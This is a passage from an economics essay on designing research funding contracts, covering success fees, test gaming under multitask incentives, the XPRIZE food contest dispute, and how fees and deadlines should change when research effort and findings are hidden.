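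The second experiment used success rates from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs. The buyer ran two tests and could then run eight more. When tests were cheap, the buyer under the best contract ran the extra tests only on work that had passed both initial ones. When tests were more expensive, the buyer ran them only on work that had failed both, and at a high enough price ran none. This switch probably happened partly because work failed both tests less often than it passed both, so fewer extra tests were needed. The strongest model solved 65% of the problems, so in the simulation it passed both initial tests 42% of the time and failed both 12% of the time. These results are calculations from benchmark data, and no AI company had to respond to a real contract.

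### Work that the test leaves out

In the inspection models, performers cheat by choosing among a few known shortcuts. A less obvious option is to work hard on whatever the test measures and neglect everything else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went beyond drilling and gave her pupils the answers.

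Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, even though delays are common and miserable and the bonus would be easy to write into the contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the bonus would draw the builder's attention away from care and workmanship, which the homeowner cannot measure. They prove that a fixed wage beats any bonus when the unmeasured work is essential, measured and unmeasured work compete for the worker's attention, and the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus. The result holds even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

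Suppose a sensor's value equals the days the team spends on accuracy multiplied by the days it spends on durability. On a fixed wage, the team willingly works 100 days and splits them evenly, as the charity asks, so the sensor's value is 2,500. With a bonus for accuracy, the team works 140 days but spends them all on accuracy, so the value is zero.

A success fee tied to one test is a very strong bonus, so this is a serious objection to paying on delivery. The objection is weaker where the test covers nearly everything the funder wants, and where performers would do little without the fee.

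Past data can make a measure look safer than it is. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that when pay depends on something other than the funder's objective, the contract will generally fall short of the ideal, even if the performer doesn't mind risk. How far short it falls depends on whether the effort that improves the measure also improves what the funder values. Sensors that do well on laboratory samples may usually do well in village wells too, but that can change once a team can earn £5m for laboratory results alone, because the team then has a reason to design its sensor for the samples rather than the wells.

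Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. The charity could pay one team for the detection chemistry on delivery and give another team a grant to make the casing durable. This doesn't help when the same design decision affects both the chemistry and the casing. Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, notes the prediction that employers typically won't use explicit performance contracts for complex jobs, where workers have many ways to shift their effort.

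### Fixed criteria or judges' discretion

Judges can notice what a fixed test leaves out and refuse to reward an entry that games it, but they can also turn down an entry that deserves to win. A contest run by XPRIZE, a non-profit that designs large technology prizes, shows how badly judging can go.

XPRIZE opened its Feed the Next Billion competition in December 2020 with a purse of $15m. The main sponsor was ASPIRE, part of the Abu Dhabi government's research council. Teams had to make a substitute for chicken breast or fish fillet that matched the original's taste, texture, versatility and nutrition and had a smaller environmental footprint. In its guidance for entrants, XPRIZE promised $7m for the most innovative and practical solution that met the requirements, and $2m and $1m for second and third place at the judges' discretion. To win the top prize, a team therefore had to meet an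 absolute standard and also beat the other entrants.

Midway through the contest, a rule change gave the sponsor a 90-day right of first refusal over competitors' future investment and licensing deals, according to the AgFunderNews article *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*. Several companies left in early 2023, arguing that no firm seeking venture capital could accept the rule. Six teams reached the final in Abu Dhabi in July 2024. A release published on the business site Zawya before the judging said the winner would be announced on 30 October, but in late September the finalists learned by email that there would be no grand prize.

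XPRIZE's *UPDATE ON FTNB* (2024) said the teams had come close to meeting a deliberately high standard. All of them had matched the protein content of the real product, and XPRIZE had paid out $3m at an earlier stage. The update added that XPRIZE's independent judges had "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner.

Four of the six finalists publicly objected. They read the rules to mean that any team that met all the pass/fail criteria would be scored, and the three highest scorers would win. They said everyone had passed. One of the judges, the food scientist Kantha Shelke, told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the public guidelines contained no minimum score. Another source guessed that the sponsor had found none of the products worth investing in, but offered no evidence.

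The competitors also described the distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom predict. One said teams had diverted resources from products they could sell to products designed for the contest. Raising the protein to the required level, for example, could make the food less pleasant to eat.

Discretion may have saved XPRIZE from paying $10m for food that met every formal criterion but did not taste like chicken. Some of the finalists said they would not have entered had they known this could happen, and performers in future contests will allow for the risk of an unexpected refusal. If the sensor team expects judges to turn down one in three sensors that meet the specification, its chance of payment drops from 20% to about 13%, and the fee it needs rises from £5m to £7.5m.

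A published minimum score would have removed the main ambiguity and still left the judges free to assess taste. A funder can also promise to spend the prize money on the same cause if nobody wins, so that it saves nothing by refusing to award the prize. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that more accurate objective measures can sometimes justify giving judgement more weight. When the two sides expect to keep working together, better measures make that relationship more valuable, so the payer has more to lose by breaking its promises.

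Since that contest, AI has made it much easier to enter any competition that judges written work. If three experts each spend half a day on an entry, at £800 a day, judging 50 entries costs £60,000 and judging 1,000 costs £1.2m. The natural response is to inspect only some entries closely, but it is now harder to choose which ones. Clear prose and a tidy list of references were once modest evidence of effort, and a model can now produce both in minutes. The funder needs a first test that is harder to fake, such as code that runs or a prediction about an experiment that nobody has done yet. A refundable deposit would also discourage careless entries, though it would be hardest on small teams that already struggle to finance research before payment.

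## How much of the pay should depend on success?

A funder that can check delivery could make the whole payment depend on it, or pay a salary plus a smaller reward for success. A bigger reward gives the performer more reason to work hard, but the performer also loses more money if the project fails through bad luck.

### Trading incentives against risk

*Agency Costs and Innovation* (Holmström 1988) uses a simple model of this trade-off. The performer chooses effort *e*, which raises the expected value of the result by the same amount. Luck then adds or subtracts a random amount with variance σ². The funder sees the total but cannot tell effort from luck. It pays a fixed salary plus a share *a* of the value. Effort costs the performer *ke*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The funder is indifferent to risk, but the performer would give up *ra*²σ²/2 of its average pay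 to avoid it, where *r* measures how strongly the performer dislikes risk.

With a share *a*, the performer gains *ae* from its effort and bears a cost of *ke*²/2, so its best choice is *e* = *a*/*k*. The funder and the performer together then gain

*a*/*k* − *a*²/2*k* − *ra*²σ²/2,

which is the value created, less the cost of effort and the burden of risk. A slightly larger share stops adding to this sum when 1/*k* − *a*/*k* − *ra*σ² = 0, so the best share is

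*a* = 1 / (1 + *rk*σ²).

The salary only settles how the two sides divide the gain.

Suppose the first £1m of expected value costs a team £0.5m of effort and the second costs £1.5m. Then *k* is 1, with sums in millions of pounds. A team that values money by the logarithm of its wealth has an *r* of about one divided by its reserves. Suppose also that the value of routine engineering has a standard deviation of £0.5m, compared with £3.2m for a one in five chance of a sensor worth £8m.

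| Work | Team's reserves | Best share of the value | Joint gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine engineering | £2m | 89% | £444,000 |
| Sensor research | £10m | 49% | £247,000 |
| Sensor research | £2m | 16% | £82,000 |

If the team were indifferent to risk, the best share would be 100% and the joint gain would be £500,000. But a small team doing speculative research should get most of its pay as salary. Paying a salary also costs far less than the £31m success fee such a team would otherwise need to take part.

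The formula simplifies in several ways. It assumes that luck follows a bell curve, although the sensor either works or doesn't. It allows the performer's pay to fall below zero, which limited liability rules out. It also assumes that a court could measure the value in money, that both sides start with the same beliefs about the project, and that the team makes no effort without a share. But many researchers work hard on a salary out of curiosity or for their reputation, which is a reason to set the share even lower.

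### Why results are a poor guide to innovative work

Holmström lists five features of innovation that make it expensive to motivate. It is risky and unpredictable, and it depends heavily on effort the funder cannot see. It also takes a long time, with several stages at which someone may stop it, and each project is unlike the others. When ten firms lay similar pipes in the same wet summer, a customer can compare them and allow for the weather, but a sensor team may have no comparable rival.

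In the model, the funder should watch the work more closely as the outcome becomes a less reliable measure of effort. The funder can also limit what else the performer may do. An employee who has to come into an office has fewer attractive ways to spend the day, so the employer can offer a smaller bonus and still get the work done. If the funder can hardly measure the main task, it may do best to forbid outside work and pay a flat salary.

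The cost of incentives can also distort the choice of project. In the table, the team with £2m creates about £360,000 more value through effort on routine engineering than on the sensor. The charity should therefore choose the sensor only if it is worth at least that much more for other reasons, even though the charity itself is indifferent to risk.

Holmström also shows why a funder should avoid giving one team a mixture of safe and risky projects. Suppose two teams, each with £2m, share two routine projects and two like the sensor, and the charity sees only each team's total output. If each team takes one of each kind, the risky project lowers the best share to 28% for both, and the total gain is about £550,000. If one team takes both routine projects and the other takes both risky ones, the total gain is about £1.05m, because the charity can give the routine team a strong incentive. Holmström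 uses this argument to explain why large firms, which have to run routine production well, might be worse at radical research, though he grants that the evidence that they are worse is debatable.

### Trying a new method

In the linear model, the performer decides only how hard to work. A research team must also choose between a known method and a new one that will probably fail. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies this choice over two periods. In each period, the performer can shirk, use the known method, or try a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. At first the new method is less likely to succeed than the known one, but if it succeeds, everyone learns that it is probably better.

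*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) gives a numerical example of the model, a prospecting game. Mountain 1 yields 100 gold nuggets half the time. Mountain 2 has a 35% chance of being rich. If it is rich, it yields 100 nuggets every time, and if not, it yields nothing. Digging costs the prospector 0.25 nuggets on Mountain 1 and 0.75 on Mountain 2, and staying home is free.

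A prospector who digs on Mountain 1 in both periods finds 100 nuggets on average. If the prospector instead starts on Mountain 2 and switches to Mountain 1 unless Mountain 2 is rich, the haul averages 35 in the first period and 67.5 in the second, or 102.5 in total. The employer therefore wants the prospector to explore. The table shows what a prospector who is indifferent to risk would do under five contracts. The contract in the last row comes from applying Manso's formula for the cheapest contract to this game.

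| Contract | What the prospector does | Average pay, in nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nugget per period | Stays at home | 2 |
| 10% of all the gold | Digs on Mountain 1 twice | 10 |
| 27% of all the gold | Tries Mountain 2 first | 27.7 |
| 10% of the gold from the second period only | Tries Mountain 2 first | 6.8 |
| 6.4 for two successes; 0.5 for a success after a failure | Tries Mountain 2 first | 2.4 |

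If the prospector gets 10% of all the gold, exploring raises the prospector's average pay by a quarter of a nugget but costs about 0.7 nuggets in extra digging. The employer could make exploring worthwhile by raising the share to 27%, but that is very expensive. The employer does better to ignore first-period gold when setting pay, because exploring puts the prospector at a disadvantage in that period.

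The cheapest contract pays nothing for an early success followed by a failure. An early success is weak evidence of exploring, because it is more likely on Mountain 1 (50%) than on Mountain 2 (35%). Two successes in a row are better evidence, because an explorer achieves them 35% of the time and a prospector who stays on Mountain 1 achieves them 25% of the time. The small payment for a success after a failure keeps the prospector working in the second period.

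Sometimes the cheapest contract rewards early failure. Suppose the known method works 60% of the time and an untried one has a 45% chance of always working. A performer who tries the new method is then 1.38 times as likely to fail at first as one who uses the known method, but only 1.25 times as likely to succeed twice. If the performer would otherwise stick to the known method, paying for early failure is a cheaper way to get it to explore than paying for two successes. A shirker would also collect that payment, so the contract must also reward later success enough to make shirking unattractive.

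All this depends on the funder keeping its promises. Manso shows that when the funder wants exploration, a series of short contracts always costs more than one long contract, and may not work at all. Threatening to end the project after an early failure can stop a performer from shirking, but it can also push the performer towards the known method. A performer who is exploring needs to learn promptly how the first attempt went, because the plan depends on switching if it failed.

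This is a reason for a research funder to prefer a single success fee with a distant deadline. A team that has a bad first year can still earn the full fee if it survives that year, whereas a milestone payment for early results may reward the familiar approach. The argument is weaker if the new method can produce a spectacular early result that the old one could not. Manso accepts that the best contract might then reward that result straight away.

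Paying for a failure is safer when the failure produces evidence. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* (Wang, 2023) models a funder that hires a researcher to run an experiment, such as a vaccine trial, and pays according to the findings, including bad news. Only the researcher knows what its experiments cost. Wang shows that if the researcher first declares its costs, and the payment for each finding depends on that declaration, the funder does as well as if it could observe the method as well as the findings. This may be why grant applications include budgets. Without the declaration, payment on results does as well only under a further condition on how the experiments should vary with the researcher's costs. The model assumes that the researcher can't hide or falsify a finding, so it suits a registered trial better than private laboratory work.

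### Evidence from a lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso tested these ideas in laboratory experiments with 379 people. In the main experiment, each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar content and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The school was the best location, but it needed a very different recipe.

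| Pay | Participants | Early rounds spent away from the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profit from all 20 rounds | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profit from the last 10 rounds | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Half the profit from the last 10 rounds, but dismissal after round 10 if profits were under 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs for anyone dismissed | 78 | 59% | 65% |

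The early rounds are the first ten, and the last column leaves out people who were dismissed. People who were paid nothing for the first ten rounds made the highest average profit over the whole game, at 111 francs a round, compared with 102 for those on fixed pay and 96 for those on ordinary profit-sharing. Fixed pay left people free to explore, but they spent less time on each decision and kept poorer records. Under ordinary profit-sharing, cautious people explored less than bold ones.

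Participants might have taken the contract itself as a hint about the best strategy. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing contracts and had each person roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got the contract that ignored early profits, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those who got the other contract.

They also had 30 people play the prospecting game. With a 35% chance that Mountain 2 was rich, 24 tried it first when only second-period gold counted, against 9 when all the gold counted. But tolerating early failure helps the employer only if the new method is promising enough to be worth trying. When the chance was only 5%, 17 people stayed at home in the first period under the contract that ignored it, and the employer's average profit was 59 nuggets instead of the 76 it would have made with an ordinary share.

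Random assignment makes this good evidence that the contracts caused the difference in behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in real research, because the participants played for only about an hour, earned $24 on average, and always had a better location to find.

### Howard Hughes investigators

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for a similar effect among working biologists supported by two funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets its researchers choose their own direction, made five-year awards at the time. Its first review was lenient, and it phased out funding if it did not renew an award. A typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was shorter, covered a specified project and was harder to renew after a failure. Both funders paid in advance, so the comparison concerns tolerance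 of failure and is not direct evidence about payment on delivery.

The study compared changes in the output of 73 investigators whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with changes in the output of 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. It weighted the prize-winners so that their earlier records resembled those of the investigators. Appointment raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also moved further into topics new to them.

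They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had published before. The study treats this as a sign that they were taking bigger risks and weren't simply rising stars. But the number of flops grew roughly in line with their total output, so this evidence is weak. Their move into new topics is better evidence that they took more risks.

Selection bias could remain because the institute's reviewers, when choosing investigators, could judge unpublished work, ambition and the quality of a scientist's next idea, none of which shows up in a publication record. If they picked people who were already about to make a breakthrough, weighting by past papers would not correct for it. Appointment also brought more money and prestige, and prestige can itself attract citations. The effect of tolerating failure could therefore be well below the headline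 figures, though the lab results make a zero effect less likely.

### When the funder does not know what the team can do

The earlier models assume the funder can list the performer's options. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asks what a funder should offer if it knows some of these options, suspects there are others, and judges each contract by its worst case. The performer is indifferent to risk and has limited liability. Under very general conditions, the best contract is linear, meaning it pays the performer a fixed share of the value.

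Suppose the charity knows that a team has a method that costs £200,000 and has a one in two chance of a result worth £10m. It offers the team 20% of the value. The known method would earn the team £1m on average, or £800,000 after costs, so the team will use another method only if it also earns at least £800,000 after costs. Since the team gets a fifth of the value, any method it chooses must create at least £4m on average, of which the charity keeps at least £3.2m. With these figures, a 20% share gives the charity the highest guarantee.

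Suppose the charity instead pays £2m for any result worth at least £5m. The known method still earns the team £800,000 after costs. But if the team finds a free shortcut with a 41% chance of a result worth exactly £5m, the team will take the shortcut, and the charity will keep only about £1.2m on average. A fixed share protects the charity because the team can't raise its pay without raising the value of the result.

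According to *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, a funder can sometimes greatly raise its guarantee by drawing the contract at random, but each contract in the draw should still be linear.

A funder can easily pay a share of a result's value when the result earns money, as a drug does through royalties. A published proof or a safety method that everyone uses for free has no revenue to share. The funder could instead pay in proportion to a judge's score, but the guarantee would then cover only the score, and someone would still have to decide how much to pay per point.

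When a result either exists or doesn't, a fixed fee for success is the same as a share of the result's value. If a theorem would be worth £10m to a funder and a failed attempt nothing, a £2m fee is a 20% share. Carroll's argument matters more when results vary in quality. It favours paying more for a better sensor over paying one lump sum for any sensor that meets the minimum standard. An advance market commitment (AMC) with a subsidy for each unit sold comes closer to that than a prize does. When nobody can put even a rough price on the result, Carroll's argument gives a funder little help in choosing the size of the fee.

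### How a large prize encourages gambles

Limited liability can make a reckless project attractive because the performer shares in the gains but not the losses. Suppose a team can work on either of two ways to treat well water, at the same cost. The steady project is certain to produce an improvement worth £2m. The gamble has a one in ten chance of producing a breakthrough worth £30m, but otherwise contaminates wells and does £3m of damage. The gamble is worth only £300,000 on average.

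| How the charity pays | Team's average pay from the steady project | Team's average pay from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the value, with the team paying 10% of any damage | £200,000 | £30,000 |
| 10% of the value, with no payment below zero | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| £200,000 for the improvement, £6m for the breakthrough | £200,000 | £600,000 |

The team would choose the steady project if it shared the losses. Because its liability is limited, it prefers the gamble even when it is paid a fixed share, and a large prize makes the gamble twice as attractive. Carroll's guarantee also fails here, because the team's pay doesn't reflect the damage the charity suffers.

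The charity could cap the payment for a breakthrough at just under £2m, which would make the gamble worth less to the team than the steady project. But the cap would also deter useful long shots. A harmless project with the same one in ten chance of a £30m breakthrough would be worth £3m on average, more than the steady one, yet the team would earn the same from it as from the gamble. No success fee can attract a team to the harmless long shot without also attracting it to the dangerous one. The charity has to separate the two another way, such as by requiring a team to pass a contamination test in a closed tank before treating a village well.

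## How should pay change as the work goes on without a result?

A research team may work for years without a result, and every failed attempt makes it more likely that the target is unachievable. The funder has to decide how long to keep its offer open, and whether the success fee should rise, fall or stay the same during that time.

### When to give up

Suppose the charity also wants a paper test strip, which would be worth £1m to it. There is an even chance that such a strip is feasible. If it is, each six-month period of work has a 30% chance of producing one. Each period costs the team £100,000.

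Out of 100 projects like this, 50 are feasible, and 15 of those succeed in the first period. That leaves 85 projects without a result, of which 35 are feasible. After one failure, the probability that the strip is feasible is therefore 35/85, or about 0.41. After two failures it is about 0.33.

| Period | Probability that the strip is feasible | Chance of success in this period | Average value of the work | Smallest fee that covers the expected cost |
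|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 15% | £150,000 | £667,000 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 12.4% | £123,500 | £809,500 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 9.9% | £98,700 | £1,013,600 |

A third period would cost slightly more than it returns on average, so work should stop after two failed periods. On this plan the project is worth £70,000 on average after costs. The first period contributes £50,000 of this and the second £20,000, allowing for the 15% chance that the team will not need a second period.

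### Why the smallest fee is not enough

The charity might offer £667,000 for a strip in the first period and £809,500 in the second. A team that worked in both periods would then break even on average. But the charity can't see whether the team is working.

Suppose the team spends the first period on something else and saves its £100,000. The charity sees no strip and assumes that an honest attempt has failed. The team knows that nobody has tried, so it still puts the probability of feasibility at 0.5 and its chance of success in the second period at 15%. A 15% chance of the £809,500 fee is worth £121,400 on average, and the work costs £100,000, so the team gains £21,400 by waiting.

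A team that shirks today stays more optimistic than the funder and so values later fees more, a problem called dynamic moral hazard. To make the team willing to start immediately, the charity has to raise the first fee too, to £809,500. Even an honest team then earns £21,400 more than its costs on average.

That extra pay gives the charity a reason to stop too soon. If it offers a one-period contract at £667,000, it keeps all £50,000 that the first period is worth. If it offers two periods at £809,500, it keeps £70,000 less the team's £21,400, or £48,600. So the charity does better with one period, even though the second would add £20,000 of value.

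A team with its own money could solve the problem by buying the project. It would pay the charity £70,000 at the start and receive the full £1m for a strip, so it would work for exactly two periods and the charity would lose nothing. Limited liability rules this out for a team that can't pay in advance.

Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, found that funding stops too early whether or not the funder can see how the team uses the money. A funder that can't see this has to leave the team extra pay, as in the example. A funder that can see it has trouble committing to cut off a team it catches idling. The project is still as promising as before, so the funder will want to keep paying, and the team knows this. In their model, the funder releases money more slowly as time passes if it can see how the team uses the money, and more quickly if it can't.

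### When the team knows its own ability

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) adds adverse selection to the problem, because only the team knows its chance of success on a feasible project. In most of the analysis, the funder can charge the team an entry fee.

A more able team should sometimes stop sooner. Suppose one team has a 30% chance per period of making the test strip if it is feasible, and another has a 90% chance. The first team should make two attempts, and the second should make only one. If the second team fails, the probability that the strip is feasible drops from 0.5 to 0.09, so another attempt isn't worth its cost.

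In this model, hidden effort and hidden ability do harm only when they occur together. If only effort were hidden, the funder could sell the project to each team at a price that matched its ability, and if only ability were hidden, the funder could reimburse each period of work. When both are hidden, the funder usually ends the less able team's contract too early and lets the more able team work for the efficient time.

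Suppose half the teams have a 30% chance of success per period on a feasible strip and half have a 40% chance. The weaker teams should make two attempts and the stronger ones three. The charity could offer the weaker teams two periods at a fee of £809,500, with an entry fee of £21,400 that leaves them just breaking even. But a stronger team that took this contract would gain about £57,600 on average, so its own contract has to let it earn at least that much. If the weaker teams' contract lasted only one period, that minimum would fall to £33,300. The second period adds £20,000 of value for each weaker team but costs the charity £24,300 for each stronger one, so the charity offers the weaker teams only one period.

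Better applicants can therefore lead to fewer results. If 45% of the teams in this example are strong, the charity gives the weaker ones a second attempt, and 32% of all projects succeed. If 50% are strong, the charity doesn't give a second attempt, and only 27% succeed.

The weaker team's fee should leave it exactly indifferent between working and shirking in every period. Write *m*ₜ for the smallest fee that covers the expected cost in period *t*, and δ for the value today of £1 paid one period later. When the stronger team should work for longer than the weaker one, the last fee equals the last *m*, and each earlier fee is

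*F*ₜ = (1 − δ)*m*ₜ + δ*F*ₜ₊₁.

If δ is 1, the fee never changes. If δ is 0.9, the fee for the test strip rises from £795,200 in the first period to £809,500 in the second. That rise is too small to make a team hide a finished strip, because £809,500 paid a period later is worth only £728,600 today.

A penalty can do the same job as a fee. Without discounting, the charity could pay the weaker team £788,100 at the start and take back £809,500 if there is no strip after two periods. Publishers do something similar when they reclaim an advance from an author who never delivers the book. Because of limited liability, most research funders would need to use fees instead. Halac and colleagues also work out a case in which the funder can't charge the team anything. Both kinds of team then earn more than their costs, and the funder typically stops both teams' work too early.

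The funder shortens the weaker team's contract only when it is uncertain whether the strip can be made. If everyone knew that it could, the funder would either turn the weaker team away or let it work as long as the stronger one. Halac and colleagues give a real example of this kind of arrangement, farming contracts in which a company sells seed and commits to buy the crop at set prices. They do not test whether those prices follow their formula.

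### Progress that only the team can see

In many projects, one advance has to come before the next, and only the team knows whether it has made the first. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs. The funder pays the running costs, and the team can divert some of that money to its own purposes, such as a pet project. Everyone knows the project is feasible, so a delay is no reason to give up on it. The funder sets a deadline only because the team could otherwise keep diverting money forever.

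Suppose the charity spends £200,000 a year on a project whose result would be worth £2m. The team could divert the money to uses worth £100,000 a year to it, but then it would make no progress. If it works honestly, it makes a breakthrough every two years on average. If the project needed only one breakthrough, the best contract would have a deadline after about 4.2 years. The reward would start at about £616,000 and fall steadily to £200,000 at the deadline, because a team that finishes early gives up more years in which it could have diverted money.

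A fixed deadline works badly when a project needs two breakthroughs. Six months before the deadline, a team that has made the first breakthrough has a 22% chance of finishing, while a team that still needs both has less than a 3% chance. The second team will stop trying and divert the money. The charity can't just cancel projects that report no progress, because every team would then report progress even if it had made none.

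Green and Taylor show that the funder should use a soft deadline. With the figures above, the charity asks for no progress report for the first 2.8 years, then asks whether the team has made the first breakthrough. A team that reports one gets 3.1 more years to finish. Otherwise, the team goes on probation, during which the charity cancels the project at random, with a chance of about 2.6% each month. A team that reports the breakthrough during probation also gets 3.1 years to finish.

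A team without a breakthrough has no reason to lie, because a false claim would let it divert money worth £311,000 over 3.1 years, and probation is worth the same to it on average. A team that has made the breakthrough prefers a guaranteed 3.1 years to the risk of cancellation on probation. The charity could instead pay unsuccessful teams to admit failure and leave, but it would then lose projects that are still worth funding.

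The funder gains a little by making progress reports slightly tiresome to file, because a team that plans to lie is certain to have to file one, while an honest team may finish the project before the report is due. The funder also gains if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second, because the best contract allows more time for the first stage anyway. The funder is worse off if the team can't tell how much progress it has made.

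Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly cancels projects at random. They see a resemblance in public agencies' vague warnings about late progress reports, although an agency could be vague for many other reasons. The charity would also find it hard to commit to a lottery, because it will be reluctant to cancel a promising project that happens to be drawn. It could draw an end date secretly at the start and leave it with a third party. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (2024), Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that when projects can suffer setbacks, a sponsor that can't commit to a lottery gives the contractor more time instead.

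### Good news that the team keeps to itself

A team may also learn something about whether its project is good. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, gives the example of a scientist who sees a promising microscope reading that nobody else can interpret. The project is either good or poor, and either kind can succeed, but only a good one is worth the work. A private finding appears only in a good project, so a team that has one knows its project is good. The finding earns nothing by itself. The funder can't see the team's effort or charge it money, but may offer any mix of wages, severance pay, payments for reports and success fees that depend on reports.

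In a numerical example from the paper, converted here into pounds, each period of work costs £100,000 and a success is worth £800,000. The project has a 75% chance of being good. A good project has a 50% chance of success in each period and a 10% chance of producing a finding. A poor one has a 10% chance of success. Nobody discounts the future.

| Success fee | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 onwards |
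|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fee that covers the expected cost without a finding | £250,000 | £294,000 | £368,000 | £478,000 and rising |
| Best contract if the charity sees findings: fee before a finding | £368,000 | £368,000 | £368,000 | No offer |
| Best contract if the charity sees findings: fee after a finding | – | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Best contract if only the team sees findings | £357,000 | £361,000 | £368,000 | £200,000 |

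If the charity can see a finding, it can cut the fee to £200,000, which just covers the costs of a team that knows its project is good. If only the team can see the finding, the team will conceal it. A team that reports a first-period finding earns nothing beyond its costs, but it can expect to gain about £126,000 if it conceals the finding and keeps working for the £368,000 fee.

Li proves that the charity can't do better than a single schedule of success fees that depends only on time and requires no reporting. During the research stage, which lasts three periods here, the fee is high and rises slightly, and every team works. In the development stage that follows, the fee is low and constant. A team with a finding continues until it succeeds, but a team without one leaves, because it would expect only about £42,000 for its next £100,000 of work.

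The charity would have gained nothing by making pay depend on reports of findings. To discourage shirking, it wants to pay as little as possible after a finding. A team that has secretly shirked is more optimistic than an honest one and expects more findings for each success, so pay that follows a finding makes shirking more tempting. But if the team would earn less by reporting a finding than by staying silent, it stays silent. So after a report, the charity pays exactly what the team could have earned by staying silent. A posted schedule does this automatically, because a report doesn't change the fee.

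The fee rises because a finding the charity can't see is worth more to the team the earlier it comes. If the team makes one in the first period, it can expect to earn about £123,000 above its costs before the research stage ends. In the second period a finding is worth £84,000, and in the third nothing. This prospect gives the team an extra reason to work early on, so the early fees can be lower. The team's growing pessimism doesn't explain the rise, because a team without a finding grows just as pessimistic when the charity can see findings, and in that case the fee is flat.

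In this example, the secrecy of the finding costs the charity only about £200 out of an expected gain of £334,000. Hidden effort costs it far more, because the team earns about £62,000 above its costs and the charity ends the research stage after three periods, although six would be efficient.

The same schedule is still the best one if the finding comes with a laboratory record that nobody could fake, because the team can still withhold the record. More frequent findings can even hurt both sides, because a period of work without one is then worse news about the project, and a team that shirks preserves more of its optimism. In one of Li's examples, raising the chance of a finding in a good project from 35% to 40% makes the funder shorten the research stage from three periods to two. The funder loses slightly, and the team's expected gain falls by more than two-thirds.

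### Comparison with NIH grants

Li compares the schedule with practice at the NIH, which requires annual progress reports and uses them to decide whether to continue a grant. The NIH generally sets each year's amount when it makes the award and does not adjust it based on what the team finds.

The comparison supports only part of the theory. NIH grants have no success fee that could rise or fall. The agency also uses the reports to decide which projects to continue, whereas under a posted schedule each team decides for itself. Ease of budgeting could explain the fixed yearly amounts equally well.

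There is some evidence that scientists withhold findings. Li cites a 1997 survey in which 19.8% of life-science faculty said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. But delaying publication isn't the same as hiding a result from a funder, and some of these scientists may have been waiting for a patent.

### Where the simple schedule breaks down

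The most important assumption is that a finding settles whether the project is good. If poor projects can also produce findings, a team keeps learning about its project after it has one, and it can combine shirking and concealment in many ways. Li gives an example in which a posted schedule is still best. The paper also proves that the funder's loss from ignoring reports shrinks to zero as findings become conclusive. There is no general answer for findings that are encouraging but not conclusive, and most early signs in research are of that kind.

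A rising fee also fails if the team can hide a success. In the example, a team that succeeded in the first period would wait for the third to collect £368,000 instead of £357,000. Li finds that the best fee in this case never rises, given a research stage of a set length and no discounting. Depending on the odds, it either stays flat during the research stage and then drops, or never changes. In the example, the best fee for a three-period research stage is constant at about £356,000.

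Sometimes a finding arrives while the team is idle. The posted fees are still the best for a research stage of a given length, among schedules in which a team without a finding works for a set time and then waits. But the funder has less reason to pay for research before a finding. If delay does no harm, the funder should wait for a finding and pay only for the work that follows.

Suppose instead that a team may privately find out that its project is poor, so that finding nothing is a good sign. If a poor project isn't worth finishing, the funder can offer the smallest fee that covers the expected cost in each period, and a team with bad news will stop on its own. If even a poor project is worth finishing, the funder would have to offer a higher fee after bad news to keep the team working, which would give teams a reason to fake bad news. The funder should then either let teams with bad news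 quit or offer everyone the higher fee, depending on how much a success is worth.

The funder must also keep to its fee schedule. If the charity set a new fee each period, it would cut the fee to £200,000 as soon as it heard of a finding, so teams would have good reason not to report one.

### Writing the milestones and the stop clause

A stop clause works only if the funder can't easily set it aside. Under the one-period contract for the test strip, the charity promises to stop after one failure. But after that failure, the charity would gain about £23,500 on average by offering a second period at £809,500. A team that expects this offer will do nothing in the first period and wait for it. The charity therefore has to make its promise hard to break, for example by promising the unspent money to another project on a fixed date. For the same reason, it should publish all the fees at the start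 and not raise them after a failure.

How the fee should change over time depends on who pays for the work. If the funder covers the running costs and the team can divert the money, the fee should fall over time, as in Green and Taylor's model. If the team covers its own costs and nobody knows whether the target is feasible, the fee should stay level or rise slowly.

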